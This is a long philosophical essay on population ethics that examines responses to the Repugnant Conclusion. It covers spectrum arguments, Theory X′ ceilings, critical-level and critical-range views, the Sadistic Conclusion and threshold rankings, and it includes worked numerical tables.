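This objection is older than Broome's paper and began in a debate about pain. In 1996 the philosopher Larry Temkin, developing an example by Stuart Rachels, compared a long life containing two years of excruciating torture with one containing four years of torture that is almost as bad. In each further life the pain lasts twice as long but is slightly milder, until the last life contains thousands of years of an annoying hangnail. Each life seems worse than the one before, but most people would prefer the hangnail to the two years of torture. Temkin used this to argue that "better than"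 is not transitive.

Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending Transitivity against Zeno's Paradox*, replied that the argument is a version of Zeno's story of Achilles and the tortoise, in which Achilles seems unable to catch the tortoise because he must close an endless series of smaller and smaller gaps. Pain could likewise be reduced endlessly, by smaller and smaller amounts, without ever falling from torture to the level of a hangnail. Broome made a similar objection in *No Argument against the Continuity of Value* (2010), a reply to Dale Dorsey, whose chain ran from the loss of a life to a headache.

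Thomas applied the point to population ethics in a doctoral thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), which was the basis for a 2018 article in *Mind*. Thomas separates two assumptions in the sequence argument. The first, Small Steps, is that a finite number of small reductions leads from any blissful level of welfare to any level barely worth living. The second, Arrhenius's Quantity, is that enough extra people can always make up for a small reduction. "Small" has to mean the same thing in both. The more generous we are about what counts as small, the easier it is to believe Small Steps and the harder it is to believe Quantity.

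Thomas suspects that Quantity seems plausible partly because we confuse it with a weaker condition, which requires the reduction in quality of life to be "sufficiently small" but lets what counts as sufficient depend on the size of the population. Broome pointed this out to Thomas in conversation. The weaker condition and Small Steps can both be true while the Repugnant Conclusion is false. This happens in a ranking by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in which each additional person counts for less than the one before.

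But Thomas prefers to answer the argument by questioning Small Steps itself. Suppose only lives with some love in them are blissful, and no amount of money is worth as much as even a little love. If a loss counts as small only when it takes away money but no love, then no number of small losses leads from a blissful life to a drab one. Quantity can then be true without exception.

Thomas grants that the case for Small Steps is strong. One life might have a hundred years of intense pleasure followed by one blank minute, and another might have one minute of the same pleasure followed by a hundred blank years. Shortening the pleasure by a millisecond at a time would take us from the first life to the second in about three trillion steps, and a millisecond of pleasure is surely a small loss.

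Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* (2022), makes Small Steps even harder to deny by describing the steps without mentioning welfare. Two lives differ slightly if they are identical except that one contains an extra second of pain. It would be hard to deny that enough extra seconds turn a wonderful life into one barely worth living, though a defender of Thomas's response can still claim that one of those seconds makes an enormous difference to how good the life is.

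### Is a fixed loss always worth it?

If we accept Small Steps, we can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by rejecting the fixed-loss premise. Thornley points out that the chain must then contain two lives, perhaps differing by a single second of pain, such that some number of the first is not worse than any number of the second. Many people find this hard to accept and may conclude that the fixed-loss premise is true after all.

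Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* (2005), thinks that Binmore and Voorhoeve found only a technical flaw, which Temkin can repair by reading the premise as being about a loss of fixed size. Carlson considers this version logically stronger but just as plausible. Pummer, in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* (2017), makes the repair part of the argument by defining a slight difference as a barely perceptible one at every step.

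Pummer then considers two ways to deny that enough extra years of pain make up for such a difference in intensity. One is that once a pain has lasted long enough, making it vastly longer hardly makes it worse. The other is that a barely perceptible difference in intensity can outweigh any number of extra years. Pummer finds both very implausible. The standard sequence presents a similar choice. Someone who rejects the step from 51.3 to 48.8 has to say either that another 9 × 10^23 people would add almost nothing, or that losing two and a half points matters more than any number of extra lives.

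Carlson also argues that people can probably distinguish only finitely many intensities of pain. If so, an endless chain of ever smaller perceptible differences is impossible, and even the shrinking-loss premise would lead to the bottom of the scale. This is a good objection for pain, but it is weaker for whole lives, which can get worse because a painful episode lasts longer as well as because it hurts more. Broome uses the point about duration to argue that welfare varies continuously.

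Broome adds that physicists haven't ruled out a smallest unit of time. If there were one, welfare might also come in tiny units, and Parfit's argument would be valid. But Substitution might then be false, because the boundary would eventually have to stop falling, though only for populations far larger than any that could exist. Broome concludes that such units would make no difference to ethics. Setting aside impossibly large populations is slightly odd in a debate about 10^100 people, but he is right that nobody has a reliable intuition about losing the smallest possible unit of welfare.

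Broome's main reply to people who find the fixed-loss premise attractive is that they shouldn't trust the attraction. Many people don't even accept Substitution. When economists value a road safety improvement, they count the lives saved but don't think to count the children the survivors will go on to have. Broome also doubts that we can intuitively distinguish the fixed-loss premise from the shrinking-loss one, since they differ only in the order of their quantifiers. We may therefore seem to support a fixed loss when we actually support a shrinking one.

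That is a good reason to distrust our reaction to the general principle, but it has less force against our reactions to particular steps. Someone who judges that a trillion people at 90.25 are better than a hundred billion at 95 isn't thinking about quantifiers. Temkin relied on reactions of this kind, and wrote that he found it compelling that some such sequence exists even if his general claims turned out to be questionable. Broome says that once we see that the boundary can have an asymptote, we should feel "no blow and no discomfort" in denying the general principle. The curve shows that the denial is consistent, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that no number of people at 48.8 would be better than 10^23 people at 51.3. However, our reactions to particular steps are much firmer near the top of the sequence than at 10^23 people.

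Parfit's Raised A Plus argument also supports fixed losses, and it doesn't depend on either kind of intuition. It lowers the level by one point each time we run it, so the levels don't converge. Broome's paper doesn't address this argument, and he acknowledges that the Repugnant Conclusion follows from stronger premises, such as some versions of utilitarianism. Anyone who thinks that the boundary for ten billion people at level 100 levels off at 50 therefore still has to reject one of the premises of the Raised A Plus argument.

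## Do extra lives count for less as the population grows?

Broome's curve gives no reason to think that extra people ever stop making up for a fixed loss of welfare. One possible reason is that extra people matter less when many already exist. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, recalls Parfit's example of Adam and Eve, who are alone in the world at welfare level 100 and could create a hundred people at level 99. On the average view, creating them would make things worse, which is hard to believe when only two people exist. But if trillions of people already existed, another hundred might seem to add very little.

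In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) defended principles on which adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. As Sider explains, Hurka compares people to members of an endangered species, which we go to great lengths to save because so few are left. Sider calls views of this kind compromise theories, because they resemble the total view when few people exist and the average view when many do.

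The simplest version is Theory X′, from Ng's *What should we do about future generations?* (1989). It multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population but never passes a limit. Parfit had used "Theory X" for the theory he was looking for, one that would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and solve the other puzzles about population. Ng argued that no such theory exists, because two of Parfit's requirements together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Theory X′ gives up one of them, the claim that adding a life worth living, without affecting anyone else, never makes the world worse. For impartial comparisons, Ng preferred the total view to Theory X′.

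### A worked example

Suppose that the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by *n* / (*n* + ten billion), where *n* is the number of people. This formula is only one of many that fit Theory X′. The fraction is a half for ten billion people and gets closer and closer to one as the population grows. For the standard sequence, it gives these values:

| Steps taken | People | Welfare level | Fraction | Value |
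|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^10 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 10^11 | 95 | 0.909 | 86.4 |
| 2 | 10^12 | 90.25 | 0.990 | 89.4 |
| 3 | 10^13 | 85.7 | 0.999 | 85.7 |
| 13 | 10^23 | 51.3 | almost 1 | 51.3 |
| 14 | 10^24 | 48.8 | almost 1 | 48.8 |
| 90 | 10^100 | 0.99 | almost 1 | 0.99 |

The first two steps are improvements and the third is not, so the stopping point is one trillion people at level 90.25. By then the fraction is almost one, so adding more people does little to offset the falling level. From the fourteenth step on, every population is worse than the first.

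Suppose that *n* people at level *w* each lose a proportion *d* of their welfare. Before the loss, the value of the population was *w* × *n* / (*n* + ten billion). As we add people, the fraction approaches one but never reaches it, so the value of the new population stays below (1 − *d*) × *w*. Extra people can therefore make up for the loss exactly when 1 − *d* is greater than *n* / (*n* + ten billion), which means that *d* is less than ten billion / (*n* + ten billion).

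For the original ten billion people, this limit is a half, which gives exactly the boundary from Broome's argument that levelled off at 50. For a hundred billion people it is about 9%, and for a trillion it is just under 1%, so no number of extra people could make up for a 5% loss. At about 10^16 people, the same is true of a loss of one part in a million.

The welfare level *w* cancels out of this rule, so the same steps starting from ten billion people at level 10 would also stop being improvements at one trillion people. If we start Dagher's sequence with 100,000 people at level 100, only the first nineteen of its 4.6 million trades are improvements. After those nineteen, there are about 2.7 × 10^16 people, all at level 99.998. Most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion do so because of what is missing from the lives at the end, but nothing is missing from these lives. A defender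 of the rule can reply that the improvements stop where two considerations balance, and that we shouldn't expect the lives there to look special. That is fair, but then this kind of ceiling doesn't capture what bothered Parfit about muzak and potatoes.

Average welfare times *n* is total welfare, so the value also equals the total divided by *n* + ten billion. This is what the average would be if the population included another ten billion people at level zero. These imaginary people make value nearly proportional to total welfare when the real population is small, but they hardly matter when it is enormous. Adding someone raises an average only if they are above it, so a new person improves the world only if their welfare level is higher than the world's current value. For example, a world of a trillion people at 90.25 has a value of 89.4, so adding someone at 85 makes it worse.

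### One ceiling or many

Theory X′ has a single ceiling on how much value the number of people can add, and everyone who exists counts towards it. In a footnote, Parfit describes a different version, in which the value of a person's existence declines with the number of other people at the same level of wellbeing. Dagher proposes something similar, arguing that no number of pinpricks would be as bad as a billion people suffering horrific torture. We might suppose that the total value of the pinpricks can never fall below −1 million, while that of the tortures is −1 billion. In the same way, lives barely worth living might have a low ceiling and better lives a higher one.

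In the worked example, the population at level 48.8 is worse than the first population but still better than any number of people at level 1. Dozens of populations lie in this middle region, and their value falls gradually. Such a chain therefore need not contain a world worse than the billion tortures right next to one less bad than enough pinpricks, although Dagher thinks it must.

Dagher tries to make the stopping point seem less strange by suggesting that we underestimate how much a slight extra pain matters when hundreds of trillions of people feel it. But a larger population also means that the trade adds more people. Both the loss and the gain grow, so large numbers don't favour stopping unless we already think that extra people count for less.

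In the standard sequence, one ceiling and many ceilings can give the same results, because everyone in each population is at the same level. They give different results when people within a population are at different levels. If we apply the formula separately to the people at each level and add up the results, adding a life worth living always improves the world. But suppose that a trillion people live at each of 200 slightly different levels between 0.5 and 1. Each group contributes about 99% of its level, so together they contribute nearly 150, while no number of people at level 100 can contribute more than 100. With more and finer levels, such lives could outweigh any population of excellent lives, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. Preventing this requires a single ceiling for all lives barely worth living, and therefore a decision about where that group ends.

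*The Saturation View* (2026), a draft from the research group Forethought, instead limits how much value each kind of experience can add. It starts from the thought that a vast number of varied, wonderful lives is better than the same number of copies of the best one, even though the copies contain more welfare. An experience adds value to its own kind and to similar kinds, up to each kind's limit. Slight pleasures could still add up if there were enough kinds of them, so the view assumes that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the range of possible kinds. The draft presents this assumption as a way to get attractive results, including avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, so the assumption isn't an independent reason to think that conclusion is false.

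### People we cannot affect

The best-known objection to a single ceiling is that it violates separability. Sider presents a version by the philosopher James Hudson, in which someone creates a hermit who will live a good life and never interact with anyone. Whether this improves the world should not depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, but in the worked example it does. Suppose the hermit would be at level 60. If the only other people who ever live are ten billion at level 100, the world's value is 50, and the hermit improves it. If a trillion people also lived long ago at level 90, the value is about 89, and the hermit makes the world worse.

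People we cannot affect also change which trades are worthwhile. Suppose a trillion people live on a distant planet while Earth goes through the standard sequence. If the distant people are at level 98, even the first step makes things worse. If they are at level 50, the first three steps are improvements, so the stopping point moves to ten trillion people on Earth. We would therefore need to know how well off the distant people are to decide whether to trade quality for numbers on Earth.

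Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a more general result. If the unaffected population is large enough, the average view and views like Theory X′ rank our options the same way as a view with a critical level equal to that population's average welfare. In the worked example, a new person improves the world only if their level is above its current value, and an enormous unaffected population keeps that value close to its own average. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real unaffected population, which may include past people, animals and distant aliens, is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. If so, a view meant to make the trade depend on how many people there are would in practice make it depend on the unaffected population's average welfare. If that average were close to zero, the view would behave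 almost like the total view.

Hurka accepts that adding a person whose well-being is below average can make the world worse. The comparison with endangered species may help here. One more tiger seems to matter more when few are left, and the last tigers on Earth might reasonably seem less precious if we learned of another planet full of them. But it is much harder to believe that a hermit's good life makes the world worse because the ancient Egyptians were happy.

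Sider showed that a ceiling doesn't have to have this consequence. Sider's Geometrism lists people with lives worth living from best off to worst off. It counts the first person's welfare in full, divides the second's by a number slightly above one, divides the third's by that number squared, and so on. Adding good lives always improves the world, but if they are all at the same level, the total improvement never exceeds a fixed amount. Sider does not endorse the view, partly because it favours inequality. If the divisor is 1.01, two people at level 10 have a value of about 19.90, which is less than the 19.95 for one person at 19.95 and another at zero. The Egyptians also still matter when someone creates two hermits, because if their welfare is between the hermits', the worse-off hermit comes after all of them in the list and counts for almost nothing.

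The economists Asheim and Zuber reverse the order so that the worst-off count most. This removes the preference for inequality, but Tarsney and Thomas show that it leads to what they call the Snobbish Conclusion. In some very large populations, adding one person just below the best-off would be so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

Forethought's view makes the violation milder in ordinary cases, because distant people affect the value of a new life only if their experiences are similar to those in it. But if enough similar people exist elsewhere, good lives here still add almost nothing, and the debate is about cases with enormous numbers of people.

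### Lives of suffering

Parfit objects that we can't apply a ceiling to lives full of suffering, because additional suffering never becomes less bad. Under the example formula, a trillion people with a welfare of −100 each have a total value of −99. With a million times as many people, the value would be about −100, so the additional agony would make the world only about 1% worse.

We could limit the value of good lives in any one period but not the badness of bad ones. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, describe why Parfit rejected a view like this in 1984, using a case he called the Absurd Conclusion. In an enormous population, nearly everyone has a life far better than ours, but one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. On this view, the outcome would be very bad if they all lived in a single century, but very good if the same people were spread across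 ten billion centuries.

Applying the ceiling to everyone who ever lives removes the difference between the two outcomes. But Beard and Kaczmarek point out that a very good population could then become very bad just by growing, even if the mix of good and bad lives stayed the same. Suppose good lives at level 100 follow the worked formula, while each life at −100 always subtracts as much value as the first good life adds. Ten billion good lives and one bad one have a total value just under 50. If that population grows to 10^20 good lives and ten billion bad ones, its value falls to about zero, and any further growth in the same proportions makes it negative.

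Dagher's version handles Parfit's objection better than Theory X′ does, because it can limit the total badness of pinpricks without limiting that of torture. Parfit's objection is about lives full of suffering, and a limit for pinpricks is much easier to believe than a limit for such suffering. But unless the limit rises gradually towards infinity as pains get worse, or torture has a very high limit too, there would have to be a pain whose total badness is unlimited while the total badness of slightly milder pains is limited. Forethought treats good and bad experiences symmetrically by default, and admits that the implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

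### How high must the ceiling be?

The Repugnant Conclusion is false if even one population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, but that population might have to be very large. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) argue that a plausible ceiling on the value extra lives can add is so high that variable-value views agree with the total view in many of the cases people find repugnant.

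One argument starts from the judgement that adding one happy professor from a rich country today, without affecting anyone else, would not make the world worse. It assumes we would still think so if the future turned out to be vast and much better than the present. In its example, 120 billion people lived in the past at level 1, a billion live at level 2, which is excellent by today's standards, and a trillion will live at level 10. Adding the professor, at level 2, lowers the average of about 9. For the addition not to make the world worse, the value of one more person must make up for that drop, even with more than a trillion other people. This is possible only if the value of an extra person falls very slowly as the population grows.

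Spears and Stefánsson apply this to a version of Theory X′ that multiplies average welfare by 1 − e^(−*n*/α). The larger α is, the more slowly extra people lose their value. This version counts the professor's existence as bad unless α is at least 2.35 trillion. Spears and Stefánsson then compare Parfit's ten billion excellent lives with a larger population whose members each have 1% as much welfare. To be better, the larger population needs just over 1 trillion people on the total view, 1.13 trillion on Asheim and Zuber's view with a similar adjustment, and 1.30 trillion on this version of Theory X′.

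The worked formula gives similar results. With its constant of ten billion, their imagined world has a value of about 8.95, so adding the professor makes it worse. To avoid this, we have to raise the constant to about 3.94 trillion, but then 1.34 trillion people at level 1 are better than ten billion at level 100. The standard sequence still has a stopping point, at 100 trillion people at level 81.5, but its last population is now better than its first (0.99 against 0.25). Only populations of about forty billion or more at level 100 are still better than any number of people at level 1.

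Someone who wants to keep a low ceiling can accept that the professor would make such an excellent world worse. Spears and Stefánsson think these views are either surprisingly close to the total view or surprisingly hostile to adding people. They also mention another way out, which is to limit how much any one person's welfare can contribute. If lives at level 10 count for little more than lives at level 2, the professor hardly lowers the average. But then some enormous gains to people who are already well off would make the world no better.

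They describe their results as suggestive examples, and the numbers depend on the shape of the curve. The value each extra person adds could shrink to a small fraction of its original size within the first few billion people, stay nearly constant until well past a trillion, and then fall toward zero. With the right figures, adding the professor would not make things worse, and ten billion people at level 100 would still be better than any number at level 1. But it is hard to think of a reason to believe in such a curve other than that it gives both answers.

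## Is there a level of wellbeing below which extra lives add nothing?

Under a ceiling, the trade stops because so many people already exist, and it can stop while everyone still has an excellent life. But most people dislike the Repugnant Conclusion because the lives in it are so poor. Critical-level views make the stopping point depend on quality of life. They count each life by how far its wellbeing is above or below a critical level set higher than zero, so adding lives that are worth living but below that level makes the world worse.

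Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, define the critical level as the level at which one more person, added without affecting anyone else, leaves the world exactly as good as before. On the total view, this level is zero. With a critical level of 20, the standard sequence has these values:

| Steps taken | People | Welfare level | Value of each life | Value of the population |
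|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^10 | 100 | 80 | 8.0 × 10^11 |
| 1 | 10^11 | 95 | 75 | 7.5 × 10^12 |
| 30 | 10^40 | 21.5 | 1.46 | 1.5 × 10^40 |
| 31 | 10^41 | 20.4 | 0.39 | 3.9 × 10^40 |
| 32 | 10^42 | 19.4 | −0.63 | −6.3 × 10^41 |
| 90 | 10^100 | 0.99 | −19.0 | −1.9 × 10^101 |

After the first 31 steps, a bigger gain in numbers can't rescue the trade, because each extra person subtracts value.

The number of people at the start makes no difference. If the sequence began with ten people instead of ten billion, it would still stop at level 20.4. Dagher's sequence, which stopped after nineteen trades under the worked ceiling, would now continue for about 1.6 million trades, until everyone was just above level 20. People we cannot affect make no difference either, because critical-level views satisfy separability. Blackorby and colleagues see this as a practical advantage because we know very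 little about how many people lived in the distant past or how well off they were.

### The Sadistic Conclusion

The population at level 19.4 is a serious problem for the view. Its members have lives worth living and are only slightly worse off than the people at 20.4, but the population's value is far below zero. Ten billion people in agony at −100 subtract 120 each, or 1.2 trillion in total. On this view, a world containing only those ten billion people is better than a world of 10^42 people at level 19.4, and so is a world of 10^39 people in agony.

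Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, states this objection in two forms:

- **The Sadistic Conclusion:** when we add people without affecting anyone who already exists, it can be better to add people with lives not worth living than people with lives worth living.
- **The Strong Sadistic Conclusion:** for any population of people whose lives are not worth living, there is a worse population of people whose lives are all worth living.

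Many later writers use the name "Sadistic Conclusion" for the stronger claim, the Very Sadistic Conclusion. Any positive critical level implies both. A life between zero and the critical level subtracts a fixed amount from a population's value, so enough of these lives can subtract more than any given population in agony.

With a critical level of 20, a person at level 1 subtracts 19, so adding just seven of them is worse than adding one person in agony at −100. Lowering the critical level to 2 would raise that number to 103, but the standard sequence would then keep improving for 76 steps, until everyone was at level 2.03.

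Parfit thinks the word "sadistic" is unfair, because people who hold this view would regret that anyone lived in agony. But he cannot see how the view could be true. Subramanian, in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, argues that the conclusion may be less of a threat to critical-level views than it appears. Any defender has to explain why we should regret the seven people at level 1, who are glad to be alive, more than the one person in agony.

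Views with a ceiling have the same problem. Arrhenius considers a version of Theory X′ in which each extra person counts for 90% as much as the one before. Suppose one person exists, at level 100. Adding two people at level 1 makes the world's value about 92, while adding one person at level −1 makes it about 94. On this view, adding the unhappy life is better because the two happy ones lower the average more.

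Blackorby and colleagues prove that certain rankings of populations must imply either the Repugnant Conclusion or the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. This holds for any complete ranking that meets a few basic conditions, never recommends, for its own sake, adding lives not worth living, and makes comparisons that don't depend on how well off unaffected people are. Roughly, if the critical level is zero, enough barely good lives can be better than any good outcome, and if it is higher, enough lives below it can be worse than any bad outcome. Blackorby and colleagues choose a positive critical level.

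### Lives just above the critical level

Even with a critical level, numbers can outweigh quality as long as the lives are above that level. If the level is 20, any population of more than eight trillion people at 20.1 is better than ten billion people at 100. So critical-level views imply a weaker form of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the lives are just above the critical level instead of just above zero.

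Parfit thinks the conclusion would be significantly less repugnant if those lives were "reasonably good", as Broome supposes. This suggests setting the critical level high, but *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions without Dropping Standard Axioms in Population Economics* (2025) calls a high level a "double-edged sword". If lives just above the level are reasonably good, so are lives just below it, yet enough of the lives below it would count as worse than any amount of agony.

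Critical-level views face a problem that Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, calls Maximal Repugnance. Suppose we take a life just above the critical level, remove the pleasure of a gumdrop and add the pain of a hangnail, so that it falls just below. On this view, enough lives of the slightly better kind are better than any population of wonderful lives, while enough of the slightly worse kind are worse than any population of awful ones. Wherever we put the critical level, at least one of these claims is hard to believe. Mulgan showed the same thing about the zero point on the total view, so adding a critical level only changes the level of wellbeing at which the problem arises.

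Because these views subtract the critical level once for each life, they also depend on where one life ends and another begins. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, imagines a machine that replaces some of Emile's cells with those of a new person, Leah. At low settings Emile walks out almost unchanged, and at the highest setting the person who walks out is exactly like Leah. Suppose there are 5 units of welfare before the machine and 4 after it, and the critical level is 4. If this is all one life, its value is 9 − 4, or 5. If it is two lives, their value is 1 + 0, or 1. So at some setting, replacing a few more cells changes the outcome from better than a single life at level 8 to worse than a single life at level 6. On the total view, the value is 9 either way. A defender could avoid the sudden drop by making the subtraction grow gradually with the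 setting, but would still have to explain why cells and memories should matter so much to how good the world is.

### Lives that count for nothing

Lives between zero and the critical level might neither add nor subtract value. Parfit calls this the Neutral Critical View. It avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding lives with no value is never worse than adding people in agony. If the critical level is 20 and lives above it count by how far they exceed it, the standard sequence improves for 31 steps, then drops to a value of zero and stays there. The last 59 populations are all equally good, so 10^42 people at level 19.4 are no better than 10^100 people at level 0.99, and no better than an empty world.

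Parfit calls the resulting problem the Callous Conclusion. When people's lives are worth living but below the critical level, it would be no worse if those lives were barely worth living. A trillion people at wellbeing level 19 would be no better than the same trillion at level 1. This violates one of the conditions in the impossibility theorems, that if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher wellbeing is better.

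The trouble comes from taking "adds nothing" to mean "leaves the world exactly as good". Suppose that adding a person at wellbeing 19 leaves the world exactly as good, and that adding a person at 1 does too. By transitivity, the two additions are equally good, although one person has a much better life than the other. Anyone who thinks that adding people in this range is neutral must therefore mean something else by "neutral".

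### A range of critical levels

On critical-range (or critical-band) views, adding a person whose wellbeing falls within a certain range doesn't make the world better, worse or equally good, so the old and new worlds are incommensurable. A population has a separate value for each critical level in the range, and one population is at least as good as another if and only if its value is at least as great on every level. For example, Thornley compares one person at level 5 with three people at level 2, using a range from 0 to 4. The three people have the higher value on a critical level of 0 (6 against 5), but the one person does on a critical level of 4 (1 against −6), so neither population is better.

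Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson proposed such a view in 1996, and the philosophers Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended versions of it. In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome uses a similar range but attributes it to vagueness about where a single critical level lies.

The range avoids the Callous Conclusion because someone at 19 contributes more than someone at 1, whichever critical level in the range is used. Adding the person at 19 is therefore better, though neither addition is better than adding nobody.

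If the range runs from 0 to 20, the first 31 steps of the standard sequence are improvements at every level in the range. The thirty-second is also an improvement at a level of 0, which is the total view, but it makes things much worse at a level of 20, so the populations before and after it are incommensurable. The improvements stop at the same point as on the critical-level view, but no population after the thirty-first step is better or worse than any earlier one. The last population is therefore not better than the first, so this view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

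It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because on a critical level of 0 a life worth living always adds value and a life not worth living always subtracts it. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, points out that this requires the range to extend down to zero. If it ran from 3 to 20, adding 52 people at wellbeing 1 would be worse than adding one person at −100 on every critical level in the range.

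Weaker versions of both conclusions remain. The ten billion excellent lives are not better than the 10^100 lives at level 0.99, and adding one person at −100 is not worse than adding seven people at level 1. Enough people just above 20 are still better than any population of excellent lives, as on the critical-level view. But the range avoids Maximal Repugnance, because the lives that can outweigh anything good are above 20 and those that can outweigh anything bad are below zero, so they differ by more than a hangnail.

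### Very good worlds and very bad ones

Broome objected that neutrality of this kind is greedy, because neutral lives can swallow up goodness and badness elsewhere. Suppose that one person lives at level 100. We lower that person to 91 and add someone at level 10. We seem to have done one bad thing and one neutral thing, so the result should be worse. But if the neutral range runs from 0 to 20, the result is not worse, because the total measured from a level of 0 rises from 100 to 101. If we do this 22 times, the first person ends up at −98 alongside 22 people at level 10, and that world is still not worse than the one with a single excellent life.

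Thornley shows how far this goes. For any very good population and any very bad one, there is a third population that is not worse than the very good one and not better than the very bad one. For example, compare 200 billion people at level 10 with ten billion in bliss at 100 and ten billion in agony at −100:

| | Value on a critical level of 0 | Value on a critical level of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people at 100 | 1 trillion | 0.8 trillion |
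| 200 billion people at 10 | 2 trillion | −2 trillion |
| Ten billion people at −100 | −1 trillion | −1.2 trillion |

On this view, the world of people at level 10 is not better than the world of agony, even though all their lives are worth living. Rabinowicz and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who are among those who accept greedy neutrality, can reply that "not better" is a much weaker verdict than "worse", the verdict a critical-level view implies here. It is weaker, but most people who reject the Sadistic Conclusion would also be confident that the world of agony is worse, and on this view it isn't.

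Broome also objects that the range is ad hoc. Typical cases of incommensurability involve a conflict of values, as when Sartre's student had to choose between fighting in the war and caring for his mother. But adding a good life only gives us more of something we already value. Nebel agrees, arguing that if two options are on a par, each should be better than the other in some way, and adding a good life doesn't seem to make things worse in any way. A defender of the range might reply that the larger world is worse according to some critical levels. Nebel thinks this isn't a way of being worse, just as one president isn't worse than another in some way merely because a pundit says so.

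Gustafsson applies incommensurability to individual lives. Lives within the range are neither good nor bad for the people who live them, and not exactly neutral either. As Thornley explains, enough lives barely worth living can then be better than any population of excellent lives, but this is less troubling because a wide range separates those lives from lives worse than nothing. Gustafsson's view still makes neutrality "greedy", meaning that adding lives within the range can offset a loss to other people, so that the combined change is not worse overall.

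### A threshold that depends on numbers

A range is only one way to leave some populations unranked. In *Population ethics with thresholds*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) study a larger class of rankings, each with a single critical level and a threshold. One population is at least as good as another if its value, counted from the critical level, is greater by at least the threshold, which depends on the difference between the two population sizes. For populations of the same size the threshold is zero, so the one with more total welfare is better. To keep the ranking transitive, the threshold for a combined difference, such as 5, must not exceed the sum of the thresholds for its parts, such as 2 and 3.

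Bossert and colleagues prove that these are exactly the rankings that meet a short list of conditions. Populations of the same size must be ranked by total welfare. For each number of people we might add, there must be some welfare level at which adding them makes the world neither better nor worse. The range of such levels must be limited, symmetric around a fixed midpoint, and independent of who already exists.

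If the threshold is proportional to *k*, the number of people added, it produces a critical range. For example, a critical level of 10 and a threshold of 10*k* give a range from 0 to 20. Bossert and colleagues also introduce rankings with a constant threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 and a critical level of 10, adding a thousand people is neutral if they are between levels 9 and 11, but adding a million is neutral only if they are between 9.999 and 10.001. Because the range shrinks as more people are added, neutral lives can't offset more than a fixed amount of goodness.

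The table shows how some members of the class behave. Its last column concerns the principle that Theory X′ gives up.

| Critical level | Threshold for a difference of *k* people | Avoids the Repugnant Conclusion? | Avoids the Sadistic Conclusion? | Adding good lives never makes things worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (the total view) | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0 (a critical-level view) | Yes | No | No |
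| 10 | 5*k* (a range from 5 to 15) | Yes | No | No |
| 10 | 10*k* (a range from 0 to 20) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 10*k* + √*k* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 1,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 0 | 1,000 | No | Yes | Yes |

The last row differs from the theorem that Bossert and colleagues state, in which a ranking with a critical level of zero avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if its threshold is always positive. But the total wellbeing of two trillion people at level 1 exceeds that of ten billion people at level 100 by a trillion, far more than a threshold of 1,000. Any constant threshold fails in the same way once the population is large enough. With a critical level of zero, the threshold has to grow in proportion to *k*.

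With a positive critical level, a constant threshold again implies the Sadistic Conclusion. If the level is 10 and the threshold is 1,000, adding 124 people at level 1 is worse than adding one person at −100. It also makes the ranking insensitive to small numbers of terrible lives. Adding nine people at −100 lowers the value by only 990, which is below the threshold, so it doesn't make the world worse.

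A view with a critical level of 10 avoids the Sadistic Conclusion only if its threshold is at least 10 for every person by which the populations differ in size. With any such threshold, whatever its exact shape, 200 billion people at level 10 are again neither worse than ten billion in bliss nor better than ten billion in agony.

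## Can enough excellent lives be better than any number of mediocre ones?

On critical-level views, mediocre lives never count in the world's favour. On other views they do, so a trillion mediocre lives are better than a billion, but no number of them could be better than enough excellent lives. On these views, the threshold is a difference between kinds of good. Excellent lives contain things that mediocre lives lack, such as love, understanding or great art, and no quantity of lesser goods makes up for losing them.

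### Higher pleasures and oysters

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He held that one pleasure is of a higher kind than another if people who know both well wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other that they could enjoy. He ranked the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments above those of mere sensation.

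J. M. E. McTaggart came to the opposite conclusion in 1927. He compared a million years rich in knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with the life of a barely conscious, oyster-like creature that feels slightly more pleasure than pain. He thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and predicted that many people would find this repugnant. Nebel does, and so does Parfit (1986). In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit imagined choosing between a Century of Ecstasy and a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. Every day of the Drab Eternity would be worth living, but Parfit believed that no number of those days could be as good for him as the century. Sidgwick had objected to Mill that comparisons of quality must come down to quantity. Parfit replied that this is true only if all pleasures lie on one scale of value.

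A ceiling on the value of mild pleasure would also imply that the century is better. But Nebel finds it hard to believe that pleasure loses value for a creature that never gets bored and remembers nothing. The second half of its life could contain exactly the same experiences as the first and seems to add just as much.

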